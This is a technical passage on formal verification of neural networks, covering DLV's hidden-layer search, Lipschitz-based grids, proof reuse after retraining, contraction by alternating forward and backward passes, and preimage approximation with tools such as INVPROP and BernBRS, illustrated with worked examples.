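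DLV performs steps 1 and 2 with Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether any numbers satisfy a logical formula that combines arithmetic constraints with "and", "or" and "not". DLV starts with a small box around the activations of x and enlarges it until the solver confirms that every point of Rₖ₋₁ lies in ψₖ(Rₖ). It then looks for spans that refine the previous steps. The formula for this is harder to solve than the one for searching within a layer, because it requires that for every point and every step in layer k−1, a suitable chain exists in layer k. The search within a layer only checks whether a point with a different class exists. To limit the computation, DLV varies only selected neurons and searches them in small groups.

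### Violations that no input produces

Liu and colleagues describe a counterexample found in a hidden layer as a vector that the earlier layers produce from an input in R₀ and the later layers map to a forbidden output. A vector that meets only the second condition is a spurious counterexample and does not disprove the property being verified.

In the running example, changing each hidden neuron's value by −1, 0 or +1 from the starting vector (1, 1) gives nine points, three of which violate y ≤ 2.5.

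| Hidden activations | Output y | Only input that produces them | In the input box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | (2, 0) | No |
| (2, 1) | 3 | (1.5, 0.5) | No |
| (1, 2) | 3 | (1.5, −0.5) | No |

For (2, 2), both neurons are on, so x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = 2. The only solution is (2, 0), which is outside the box. All three violations are spurious. They arise because the square R₁ is larger than the true image, the triangle a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2.

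DLV maps a vector back one layer at a time and requires each intermediate vector to lie in that layer's region. It applies the inverse function for sigmoid layers and uses the solver for piecewise-linear ones. If several inputs produce the same hidden vector, the network gives them the same class, so any of them can be used to test it. The choice can still matter because the input must also lie in R₀. A vector chosen in one layer may have no valid preimage in the layer before, even though another choice would have led to a valid input.

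To change the maximum of a max-pooling group, DLV replaces the largest element and keeps the others. Suppose the group is (3, 1) and the new maximum should be 0.5. Replacing the 3 gives (0.5, 1), whose maximum is 1, so the attempt fails, although (0.5, 0.5) would work. Such a failure does not prove that the hidden vector is unreachable.

Discarding violating vectors one by one does not complete the proof, even when all of them are unreachable. In the running example, the other six points all have y ≤ 2, but the search did not test (1.4, 1.4), which is also spurious and has y = 2.8. With a finer grid, the search would find and discard this point but still leave gaps. Pulling the whole set a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2.5 back to the input checks all such points at once.

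The search can also miss real violations that fall in the gaps, particularly when a layer has more neurons than the network has inputs. Suppose an input x in [0, 1] feeds two neurons with values x and x/3, the output y equals the first neuron's value, and the property is y ≤ 0.6. Starting from (0, 0) with spans of 0.5, the search finds the violating points (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). It discards all three because no input produces them. But the input x = 1 violates the property, since it gives y = 1, and the search misses it because its activations, (1, 1/3), lie between the grid points.

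### An experiment in two dimensions

Huang and colleagues demonstrated the search on a network that classifies points in the plane as above or below a curve. It has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each and two outputs. They trained it on 5,000 points, and its accuracy was above 99%.

The test input was (3.59, 1.11), and R₀ contained every point within 1 of it in each coordinate, so R₀ = [2.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 2.11]. With a span of 1, the input search tested nine points: the centre, the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides. All nine had the same class, so R₀ had zero variation. But some points in R₀ that the search did not test have a different class.

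In the first hidden layer, DLV selected neurons 17 and 19 out of 20 and allowed their activations to vary by 3.6 and 3.52, respectively, in either direction. Mapping the tested activations back to the plane produced a different set of points, one of which the network assigned to the other class. Zero variation therefore held in layer 0 but failed in layer 1. This is consistent with Theorem 3, by which zero variation in a deeper layer implies zero variation in an earlier one, but not the reverse.

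If two ReLU neurons are on and neither one's weights are a multiple of the other's, their activations determine both input coordinates. Equal steps in the two activations then correspond to a slanted grid in the input plane. The hidden search therefore tested a new selection of inputs, chosen by the directions in which the two neurons respond, which helps explain why it found the change. A fine enough grid in the input layer would also have found it. One example cannot establish the practical claim that hidden layers offer better directions to search in.

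The experiment detects a class change, which may or may not be a mistake by the network. If the true curve passes through R₀, the class should change there. The nine points are more informative because they show that zero variation and complete coverage by the points' boxes don't guarantee safety. Both hold on R₀, but the network is not safe there because the one remaining condition, minimality, is not met.

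### What the search proves

Huang and colleagues call DLV, their layer-by-layer analysis, sound, and complete if the manipulations are minimal. By "complete" they mean that the search finds a misclassification whenever one exists. Liu and colleagues swap the terms, calling DLV complete in all cases and sound only when its search tree is minimal. Liu and colleagues' usage fits the definition of soundness as never declaring a false property proved, since a search that misses a misclassification would wrongly report that none exists.

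In practice, DLV cannot establish that a step is minimal. Doing so requires showing that every point in its box has the same class as one of the step's two ends, which is itself a verification problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical and that checking whether a given set is minimal is generally intractable for a deep network.

If only points on a grid are allowed, each step between neighbouring points is minimal by definition, because it contains no finer steps. But Theorem 2 then covers only the grid points. This restriction is reasonable for digital images, whose pixels take 256 values each, provided that each step is a single pixel level. Even then, there are too many images to check one by one, because if each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image may change by at most one level, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, more than 10³⁷⁴. The restriction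 is harder to defend in a hidden layer, because the activations of real images generally fall between the grid points.

DLV also relaxes the refinement of steps. Huang and colleagues found that exact refinement often required very small spans and too much computation, so they introduced a precision ε. A chain in layer k then need not reach the image of a step's end exactly, as long as the image lies in the box of the chain's last step and that step is at most ε long. They set ε to 0.1 in the two-dimensional experiment and to 1.0 in the image experiments.

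With this relaxation, Theorem 3 no longer holds, and a pass in a deeper layer does not guarantee a pass even at the inputs already tested. For example, suppose a network has one input and its first layer leaves positive numbers unchanged. Let x = 1, R₀ = [0.25, 1.75] and R₁ = [0, 2]. Steps of 0.75 in layer 0 test the points 0.25, 1 and 1.75, and steps of 0.5 in layer 1 test 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The point 1.75 lies between 1.5 and 2, so the refinement is valid with ε = 0.5. Suppose also that the class differs from that of x only between 1.6 and 1.9, which later layers can arrange with a narrow spike. The search in layer 1 then finds no change, although the coarser search in layer 0 finds one at 1.75.

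Some of DLV's results are still certain. If a hidden violation maps back to an input in R₀ and the full network misclassifies that input, the counterexample is real, however the search found it. Regions that meet the covering condition remain valid enclosures, so a different method could prove the network safe on R₀ by proving it safe on Rₖ. Zero variation alone shows only that the tested vectors have the same class.

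Liu and colleagues took this into account when they wrote their own version of DLV. It computes a covering region for each layer with interval arithmetic and returns "holds" only if the last region lies inside the acceptable set. It uses the search only to look for counterexamples, so the search can take much less computation. The search changes one neuron at a time, which gives 2n chains in a layer of n neurons, whereas exploring all directions takes exponentially many. These chains do not cover the region, but the proof no longer depends on them. If the last region does not fit and the search finds nothing, the program returns "violated" together with that region. In the running example, the interval bound is 4, so the program would return "violated" without a counterexample, even though the property y ≤ 2.5 is true.

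### Replacing minimality with a Lipschitz constant

Three of DLV's authors took part in a later project that kept the grid and dropped the hidden regions. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, search only the input space and control the gaps between grid points with a Lipschitz constant. This is a number L such that

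|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

It limits how much the output can change between a tested point and its neighbours, which is the information that DLV lacked.

For the running network, L = 2 if the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any coordinate. On a grid with spacing τ, every point of the box is within τ/2 of a grid point. The largest output on a grid that includes the edges of the box is 2, so

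y ≤ 2 + 2 · τ/2 = 2 + τ.

With τ = 1, the grid has nine points and the bound is 3. With τ = 0.5, it has 25 points and the bound is 2.5, which proves the property. The constant L does not have to be exact, but a loose one requires more grid points. Multiplying separate bounds for the two layers gives L = 4, which requires τ = 0.25 and 81 points.

For a classifier, Wu and colleagues compare the margin at each grid point with the change that the Lipschitz constants of the two competing classes allow over half a grid cell. If the margin is large enough everywhere, no input between the grid points can have a different class. They also use the grid to estimate the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified one. Under the same condition, this estimate exceeds the true distance by at most half the diagonal of a cell. With n inputs, grid spacing τ and Euclidean distance, that is √n · τ/2,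 or 14τ for an MNIST image.

The grid still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the tool, DeepGame, searches it selectively and improves an upper and a lower bound on the distance as it runs. To find misclassified images on MNIST, DeepGame changed 6.1 pixels on average and took 4.1 seconds per image, while DLV changed 13.0 pixels and took 181 seconds. These figures compare the tools as attacks and don't measure how much either could prove.

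In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) use Lipschitz continuity without a fixed grid. Their algorithm uses nested optimisation to compute upper and lower bounds on a function of the outputs, choosing where to evaluate the network as it runs.

### Reusing regions when the network changes

Cheng and Yan (2020) also use regions in hidden layers, but without the point-by-point search. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, they store the regions from a finished proof and reuse them after engineers enlarge the input region or retrain the network slightly. The stored regions satisfy the covering condition in its forward form, and the last one lies inside the acceptable set.

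If only the input region grows, the verifier can check whether the new inputs still produce second-layer values inside the region stored for that layer. If they do, the rest of the old proof applies unchanged. In one example, interval arithmetic bounds a second-layer neuron by 12 on the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Extending both inputs to 1.1 raises the interval bound to 12.4, which exceeds the stored bound. But an exact calculation over the first two layers gives a maximum of 6.2, so the stored region still covers the new values.

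If the weights change, the verifier checks each new layer map against the stored regions on either side of it. These checks are independent and can run in parallel. Suppose the proof for the running network used the triangle a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, and retraining raised both output weights from 1 to 1.2. The first layer has not changed, so the triangle still covers its outputs. The second layer now gives y ≤ 2.4, and the property still holds. In Cheng and Yan's tests on a model car that follows a lane by camera, rechecking took as little as 0.16% of the original proof time.

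### Starting the proof in a hidden layer

The input region for some properties is hard to write down. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) wanted to show that a driving network from Audi never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can express "the road bends to the right" as constraints on pixels, so they trained a second, small network to recognise this feature from the activations of a late layer, and started the verification at that layer.

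The result is sound with respect to the learned definition of the feature if the starting region contains every activation vector that an input can produce. But that region may be too large for verification to prove anything. Cheng and colleagues instead propose enclosing only the activations that the training images produce. The proof then applies only while the activations stay in the region, so a monitor has to check this as the system runs.

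The three test inputs from the beginning, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), give the hidden activations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The smallest box around these is [0, 1] × [0, 1]. On that box y is at most 2, so the property y ≤ 2.5 holds as long as the hidden activations stay inside it. The input (1, 1) produces (2, 0), which lies outside the box, so the monitor would have to raise a warning even though the output is acceptable.

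For the Audi network, recording only the smallest and largest value of each neuron was often too imprecise, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the range of differences between adjacent neurons. They proved conditionally that the network does not suggest steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and they suspected that the cause was a flaw in the network.

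## Narrowing a region by alternating forward and backward passes

A verifier can combine the two directions in a proof by contradiction. It assumes that some input in X violates the property, and gives each neuron an interval that must contain the neuron's value for every such input. Forward passes tighten these intervals using the limits on the inputs, and backward passes tighten them using the assumed violation at the output. If any interval becomes empty, no input in X violates the property. If the intervals stop shrinking while all are nonempty, the property remains undecided.

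Removing points that provably break a constraint is called contraction. The contracted intervals bound the network's values only for violating runs. They do not enclose every output the network can produce on X, so a verifier must not report them as output bounds.

### Validity interval analysis

Thrun described this procedure in the 1994 paper *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, calling it validity interval analysis. The aim was to extract readable rules of the form "if the input lies in this box, the class is C" from a trained network and to prove that the network obeys each one. Testing a rule starts by assuming that its conclusion is false. If class C means an output above a threshold θ, the output neuron is assigned the interval [0, θ], and a contradiction proves the rule.

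The method handles one layer of weights at a time. It first applies the inverse sigmoid σ⁻¹ to both ends of each later neuron's interval, which gives the interval for its pre-activation. What remains is a set of linear constraints on the values xₖ of the earlier layer. For every neuron k in the earlier layer and every neuron i in the later one,

aₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ bₖ and σ⁻¹(aᵢ) ≤ Σₖ wᵢₖxₖ + cᵢ ≤ σ⁻¹(bᵢ).

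In the forward phase, linear programs find the smallest and largest pre-activation that each later neuron can have under these constraints. In the backward phase, they find the smallest and largest value of each earlier neuron. After going through all the layers, the method starts again.

Every violating run satisfies all the constraints, so its values lie between the minimum and maximum that the programs return, and no step can discard it. The method replaces a bound only when the new one is tighter, so lower bounds never fall, upper bounds never rise, and the intervals converge. They may need infinitely many rounds to reach their limit, and the limit may still contain values that no violating run produces.

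### Three rounds on the running example

Interval arithmetic can take the place of the linear programs. Given a constraint Σ wₖxₖ ≤ d on a box, the verifier limits one variable at a time by giving every other term its smallest possible value:

wₖxₖ ≤ d − Σⱼ≠ₖ min(wⱼxⱼ).

Dividing by wₖ gives an upper bound on xₖ if wₖ is positive and a lower bound if it is negative.

To prove y ≤ 2.5 for the example network, we assume y ≥ 2.5. The first forward pass puts a₁ and a₂ in [0, 2]. Since a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2.5 and a₂ is at most 2, a₁ must be at least 0.5, and the same holds for a₂. Both values are positive, so they equal their pre-activations, which therefore also lie in [0.5, 2]. The constraints x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 1 give x₁ ≥ −0.5. Because x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 also gives x₂ ≥ −0.5, and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5 gives x₂ ≤ 0.5. The second round starts from this smaller box.

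| Round | a₁ and a₂, forward | y | a₁ and a₂, backward | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2] | [2.5, 4] | [0.5, 2] | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 2 | [0.5, 1.5] | [2.5, 3] | [1, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | empty | | | |

In round three, x₂ = 0 makes both pre-activations equal to x₁, which must lie in both [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5]. Both pre-activations are therefore 1 and y is 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. This proves the property without splitting into cases. Boxes were enough when the passes alternated, although a single forward pass gives only y ≤ 4 with boxes and y ≤ 3 with the approximate star.

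Thrun's linear programs narrow the region slightly more in the first round because they use both pre-activation constraints together. Adding x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5 gives x₁ ≥ 0.5.

To prove a bound y ≤ t with t above 2, each round lowers the largest possible |x₂| by t − 2, so proving y ≤ 2.1 takes 11 rounds and proving y ≤ 2.01 takes 101. With linear bounds, one backward pass followed by back-substitution proves every bound above 2. After that backward pass, both pre-activations are positive, so both neurons are on in every violating run and the network reduces to y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

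Alternating passes can also fail to narrow any interval. Four ReLU neurons can compute the function |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, which never exceeds 2 on the box. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron's value to [0, 2]. Requiring the four values to sum to at least 2.5 doesn't raise any neuron's lower bound, because the other three could contribute 6. More rounds don't change this, so the verifier has to split the problem or use tighter shapes.

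### A sigmoid network

Forets and Schilling repeated one of Thrun's experiments on a network with two inputs, two hidden sigmoid neurons and a sigmoid output. The network was trained to compute XOR, so its output should be close to 1 when exactly one input is close to 1.

In one run, the first input lies between 0.8 and 1 and the output must be at least 0.5. Contraction lowers the upper bound on the second input to 0.41 and on the output to 0.86, while a forward pass alone allows outputs up to 0.94. The printed text gives the first input's range as [0, 2], but the published weights produce these figures for [0.8, 1]. With those weights, most of the narrowing happens early, as the second input's upper bound falls from 1 to about 0.58, 0.43 and 0.41 in the first three rounds.

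Another run confines both inputs to [0, 0.2] and again requires an output of at least 0.5. Interval arithmetic shows that the output is at most about 0.38, so the intervals become empty in the first round. This proves that the network never classifies inputs in this range as "exactly one".

### Rules for a robot arm

Thrun's main test was a network that models a robot arm with five joints. The arm stands on a table, and some combinations of joint angles would drive its tip into the tabletop. The rules had to separate safe combinations from unsafe ones.

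Thrun grew each rule from a single random combination. The method confirms that point's class, then enlarges the box around it in small steps and checks each larger box by contraction. Under one such rule, the arm is safe whenever the second joint angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°. Growing the box removed eight of the ten original limits, and the rule covered 17.1% of all combinations.

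Most rules covered far less. The first 10 rules together covered 30.2% of the space, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6% and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. According to the accompanying text, 11 rules covered over half the space, which is inconsistent with these figures. Rules that started near the boundary between safe and unsafe were small. Because that boundary is curved, no finite number of boxes can fill the space on either side of it.

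Thrun noted that the linear programs treat each layer of weights separately, which makes the intervals wider than necessary and can prevent the method from proving a correct rule. Only intervals pass from one layer to the next, so the method loses the same relationships between neurons' activations as forward propagation with boxes. Thrun suggested nonlinear optimisation over several layers at once, but warned that a fast optimiser of this kind might return rules that the network does not obey.

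### Several layers in one linear program

*Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) avoids this problem by relaxing every nonlinear function, so that a single linear program can cover the assumed violation and every layer from a given neuron to the output. The resulting bounds are sound because the relaxations never exclude a real run of the network.

The application was Decima, a network that chooses which computing job a cluster should run next. Such networks can be more than 100 layers deep when unrolled into ordinary layers, so forward errors can grow across many layers.

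In a small example from the same work, two inputs range over [0, 1] and the second output should always exceed the first. Forward linear bounds cannot prove this, but they show that one neuron in the first hidden layer lies between −0.1 and 1. The backward programs show that a violation would require that neuron's value to lie between −7.5 and −1.5. These intervals do not overlap, which proves the property before the backward pass reaches the inputs.

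The backward pass solves two linear programs per neuron, though the programs for all the neurons in a layer can run in parallel. A neuron whose interval shrinks to one side of zero becomes stable, so the next forward pass treats it exactly, as in the running example after round one. The procedure stops when a round makes no more neurons stable, usually within six rounds. The intervals may not have reached a fixed point by then. If no interval is empty, the tightened bounds go to an exact solver, which then has fewer cases to search.

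### From the output straight to the input with zonotopes

A zonotope's formulas still contain the input variables at the output, so Koller and colleagues use the formulas to translate an output constraint into an input constraint without inverting any layer.

For the running network, the zonotope's output formula was

y = x₁ + 1 + e₁/2 + e₂/2,

where e₁ and e₂ stand for the relaxation errors and lie in [−1, 1]. Together the error terms add at most 1, so y ≥ 2.5 requires x₁ ≥ 0.5. Every violating input must therefore lie in the right-hand quarter of the box.

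In general, the output has the form c + Ge + He′, where e contains the input variables and e′ the error variables added along the way. If the forbidden set is Ay ≤ b, every violating input satisfies

AGe ≤ b − Ac + |AH|1,

where 1 is a vector of ones. The last term allows for the largest possible relaxation error. Large errors therefore weaken the constraint, and if they are large enough it removes nothing.

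The smaller input box then tightens the next forward pass. With x₁ in [0.5, 1], both pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2]. The relaxation's slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the output formula becomes

y = 1.6x₁ + 0.4 + 0.2e₁ + 0.2e₂ ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property with two forward passes and one constraint between them. The bound of 2.4 holds only for the remaining quarter of the input box, but the first pass showed that the rest contains no violation.

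Once constraints are added, the region is no longer a box. Finding the smallest box around it requires solving two linear programs per dimension, so Koller and colleagues instead apply the one-variable-at-a-time step from above to the shared variables. On 45 ACAS Xu problems, exact bounds took an average of 823.3 seconds per problem, while the bounds from this step took 1.0 second. The number of subproblems barely changed, from 277.0 with exact bounds to 277.6 with the faster ones.

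They combined this refinement with case splitting and measured its effect by comparing versions with and without it. The table gives averages over the problems that both versions solved.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without → with | Time without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (5 inputs) | 1,611.2 → 651.5 | 0.7 s → 0.8 s |
| Sentence classification | 4,401.8 → 1,529.2 | 1.6 s → 0.3 s |
| Condition-based maintenance | 3.5 → 1.5 | 8.6 s → 0.1 s |
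| Lattice networks (2 inputs) | 117.6 → 110.8 | 18.7 s → 36.1 s |

The refinement cut the number of subproblems by 59.6% on ACAS Xu and by 65.3% on sentence classification, and did not increase it on any of the eight benchmarks tested. It slowed verification on three of them, all with five inputs or fewer, where simple input splitting already works well and the time saved does not make up for the extra computation. It still reduced the time for the hardest ACAS Xu problem from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds.

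Their tool matched the highest share of problems solved by any of the five best tools of the 2024 verification competition on four of the eight benchmarks. On sentence classification, it solved 89.2% of the problems, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all of them.

### Contraction inside α,β-CROWN

Linear bound propagation also yields constraints on the input as a by-product. For the running example, it gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, so a violation again requires x₁ ≥ 0.5. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) added this step to α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2025 competition. They use both the assumed violation and the sign constraints that arise when the verifier splits a neuron.

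The paper's faster method, relaxed clipping, uses a closed formula to shrink the input box to the smallest box containing all its points that satisfy one constraint. It then evaluates the stored linear bounds of all hidden neurons on the smaller box. For one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while recomputing the bounds from scratch took 10 seconds.

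Keeping only a box loses part of the constraint. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, for example, the clipped box is [0, 1] × [0, 1]. A neuron that computes 2x₁ + x₂ gets a lower bound of 0 on that box, but its true minimum under the constraint is 1, at (0, 1). Their second method, complete clipping, finds this value by subtracting a non-negative multiple β of the constraint, as β-CROWN does:

2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

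On the original box, the smallest value of the right-hand side is β − |2 − β| − |1 − β|. This function is concave and piecewise linear, so it reaches its maximum at a breakpoint, here β = 2, where it equals 1. For a single constraint, the verifier can find the best breakpoint exactly by sorting. For several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. One round of these adjustments took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while a commercial linear-programming solver stopped after ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and was about as accurate. On some benchmarks, clipping removed up to 96% of the subproblems.

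### Polynomial activations and BernBRS

Inverting a layer is easiest when its activation function is monotone, but learned activation functions need not be. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, apply contraction to networks in which every neuron has its own trained polynomial as its activation function. They write each polynomial in Bernstein form on an interval [l, u]:

σ(z) = Σᵢ cᵢBₙ,ᵢ(z), for i from 0 to n.

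The basis functions Bₙ,ᵢ are never negative on [l, u] and sum to 1, so the value of σ there lies between the smallest and largest coefficients. The first and last coefficients equal σ(l) and σ(u). A short calculation gives the coefficients on any smaller interval.

If the coefficients never decrease from one to the next, the function never decreases either, which gives a quick test for monotonicity. For instance, z² is not monotone on [−1, 1], and its coefficients there, 1, −1, 1, fail the test. On [0, 1] its coefficients are 0, 0, 1, so the verifier can certify that it is non-decreasing. Every function that passes is monotone, though some monotone functions also fail. Neurons that fail the test keep their old intervals in the backward pass.

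BernBRS inverts a certified neuron by bisection. Suppose z lies in [0, 1] and z² must be at least 0.3. The exact lower limit for z is √0.3, about 0.548. Three halvings place it between 0.5 and 0.625, and the verifier takes 0.5 as the new lower end. For an upper end, it would take the larger number. These choices can leave the interval slightly too wide but never cut off a valid value. The implementation uses 60 halvings.

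BernBRS computes inner and outer approximations of the preimage of a target set of outputs simultaneously. It works with activation patterns, each consisting of an input box and an interval for every hidden neuron. For each pattern, it alternates between forward passes that compute linear bounds and backward passes that contract the pattern. Albool and Shoukry prove that contraction never removes an input that the network maps into the target, so if the result is empty, the pattern contained no such input. When the target is the set of forbidden outputs, contracting every pattern to the empty set proves the property.

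BernBRS splits the patterns that remain undecided. The forward pass encloses each output constraint between two parallel linear functions of the input. The gap between these functions is exactly the sum of one term per neuron, and each term is the width of the neuron's relaxation times the size of its coefficient in the bound. Halving a neuron's interval cuts its relaxation width to about a quarter, so the expected reduction in the gap is three quarters of that neuron's term. Halving the range of an input slightly narrows the intervals of many neurons. BernBRS estimates the reduction from both kinds of split and chooses the one with the larger estimate.

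With many inputs, even the best halving achieves little, because a neuron's interval is much wider than the range of its typical values. For a first-layer neuron with 1,024 inputs and random weights, all but roughly 0.006% of the input box produces values within about 9% of the interval. BernBRS therefore confines several neurons to their typical ranges together and treats the rare values as separate cases. Splitting p neurons this way creates at most 2p + 1 cases instead of 3ᵖ. Sampling determines where the cuts fall, but the cases always cover the whole pattern, so a poor sample can slow verification without making it unsound.

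### How much of the preimage BernBRS finds

Albool and Shoukry first ran 859 tests on random networks with two inputs, where a fine grid shows the true preimage. None of the results contradicted the grid. They then tested image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. The input region was a small box around a test image, and the target required the margin for the correct class to exceed its median over the box, so that about half of the box belonged to the preimage.

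They trained one group of networks with increasing activation functions and limits on how unevenly hidden weight matrices stretch their inputs. They trained a second group with interval bounds in the loss. In the table, "inner" is the volume of the inner approximation divided by that of the true preimage, and "outer" is the volume of the true preimage divided by that of the outer approximation. Both ratios are 1 when the approximations are exact.

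| Network | Parameters | First group: inner, outer | Second group: inner, outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | 91,610 | 0.845, 0.851 | 0.838, 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 layers of 100 | 320,410 | 0.800, 0.852 | 0.430, 0.655 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 500 | 2,313,010 | 0.476, 0.681 | 0.018, 0.508 |
| Traffic signs, 4 layers of 500 | 2,329,543 | 0.372, 0.642 | 0.060, 0.538 |

An outer value of about 0.5 means that the outer approximation is nearly the whole box. On the largest networks of the second group, BernBRS therefore finished within minutes but excluded little of the box. Results were much better for the first group at the same size. Its activation functions are increasing by design, so every neuron passes the monotonicity test, which may account for part of the difference.

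The comparison method, given about the same time, found no inner approximation in any of the 108 runs, and its outer approximation was the whole box in 105. The authors had adapted it from an earlier method based on CROWN so that it could handle polynomial activations and compute inner approximations. They left out INVPROP and PREMAP, two tools for preimages of ReLU networks, because neither supports these activations. The results therefore do not show how BernBRS compares with the best preimage tools.

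### A running robot and a language model

In two further studies, Albool and Shoukry verified a substitute for the system of interest. The first study used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. They replaced the simulator with a linear approximation around a recorded run and merged up to 20 time steps of controller and robot into one network of 40 layers. The robot had fallen over in 8 of 50 runs. For five of these falls, BernBRS computed which earlier states lead to a fall and which do not. The proofs apply to the linear approximation, and the simulator can behave differently when the robot touches the ground.

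The second study used TinyBERT, a small language model, with a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. Albool and Shoukry trained a "student" network with polynomial activations to imitate TinyBERT's last block and the classifier. The student agreed with the original on 99.2% of the test sentences. In each of 43 sentences, they then let each of the 312 numbers that represent one word vary by up to one standard deviation. The resulting boxes contained 6,321 candidate words, counting a word once for each box it falls in.

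BernBRS certified that the student keeps the correct label for 6,320 of them and left one undecided. TinyBERT itself kept the label for all 6,321, but this was a test of individual words, not a proof. Some certified replacements change the meaning. For example, the student provably still returns "positive" when "ruthless" replaces "brutal" in the sentence about a "brutal form of charisma".

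## Enclosing the inputs behind an output from outside and inside

The exact preimage of a set of outputs contains every input that produces them, but it can have too many pieces to compute. A verifier can instead compute an outer approximation, which contains the preimage, or an inner approximation, which lies within it. For ReLU networks, INVPROP computes outer approximations and PREMAP computes both kinds, using the linear bounds that CROWN substitutes back to the input. Similar sets show which states of a machine controlled by a neural network can lead to a crash.

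### What each set certifies

An outer set contains every input in X that the network maps into the target, so any input in X outside it misses the target. An inner set contains only inputs that the network maps into the target. An input in the outer set but not in the inner set may or may not reach the target.

For the running network with the target y ≥ 1.5, the exact preimage covers 9/64 of the input box. No input with x₁ below 0.5 reaches the target, so the part of the box with x₁ ≥ 0.5 is an outer set. The limit of 0.5 is exact because the input (0.5, 1) gives y = 1.5. The smaller box [0.75, 1] × [−0.75, 0.75] is an inner set, since both neurons are on there and y = 2x₁ is at least 1.5. It covers two thirds of the preimage. Some inputs in the outer set but not in the inner set reach the target, such as (0.6, 1) with y = 1.6, and others miss it, such as (0.6, 0) with y = 1.2.

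If the target is the set of forbidden outputs, an empty outer set proves the property, and any point in an inner set is a counterexample. Removing an outer set for the forbidden outputs from X leaves an inner set for the acceptable ones, so a tool that computes only outer sets can also produce inner sets.

### Counting inputs is harder than finding one

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Their proof uses Katz and colleagues' construction, which turns a logical formula into a network. Each assignment that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the satisfying assignments. To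 keep the count finite, they assume that inputs lie on a grid, such as the numbers a computer can store.

An exact preimage written as disjoint boxes would also give this count, since one could add up the grid points in the boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, accordingly describe computing exact preimages as #P-hard.

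The 2023 work also includes an exact counting algorithm. It uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains an input that violates the property and whether it contains one that satisfies it. If the region contains both, the algorithm halves it and repeats the checks on each half. For a tiny network with two inputs, it found that 8,951 of 10,201 grid points (87.7%) violated the property. The number of verifier calls grows too quickly for the algorithm to handle even moderately large networks.

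### INVPROP: minimising over the inputs behind an output

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, build an outer set from half-spaces. They choose a direction c in the input space and look for

the minimum of cᵀx over all x in X for which f(x) lies in the target.

If m is the minimum of cᵀx over the preimage, the half-space cᵀx ≥ m contains the whole preimage. Intersecting such half-spaces for several directions c gives a convex set that encloses the preimage. A lower bound on m gives a looser but still valid half-space, so the verifier does not need the exact minimum.

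Finding the exact minimum would take a mixed-integer program. INVPROP relaxes each ReLU to its triangle, which turns the problem into a linear program, and then bounds that program without a solver. Ordinary back-substitution cannot do this directly because the constraint applies to the output and the quantity to minimise is at the input. INVPROP therefore moves the constraint into the objective. Write the target as Hf(x) + d ≤ 0 and choose multipliers γ ≥ 0. On the preimage, γᵀ(Hf(x) + d) is never positive, so

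m ≥ the minimum over all x in X of cᵀx + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d).

The right-hand side no longer has an output constraint, and back-substitution can bound it from below. Every choice of γ ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so INVPROP tunes γ together with the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent. With γ = 0, the method reduces to ordinary bound propagation.

For the running network and the target y ≥ 1.5, the constraint is 1.5 − y ≤ 0. To bound x₁ from below, the verifier uses the earlier bound y ≤ x₁ + 2:

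x₁ + γ(1.5 − y) ≥ x₁ + γ(1.5 − x₁ − 2) = (1 − γ)x₁ − γ/2.

With γ = 0, this gives only x₁ ≥ −1, which is the edge of the box. With γ = 1, x₁ cancels on the right and the bound becomes x₁ ≥ −0.5.

### Why the bounds need several rounds

Every input that reaches the target now satisfies x₁ ≥ −0.5, and x₂ still lies between −1 and 1. Both pre-activations, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, are therefore at least −1.5, where the first calculation allowed −2. On [−1.5, 2], the upper line of each ReLU is 4(z + 1.5)/7, and adding the two lines gives

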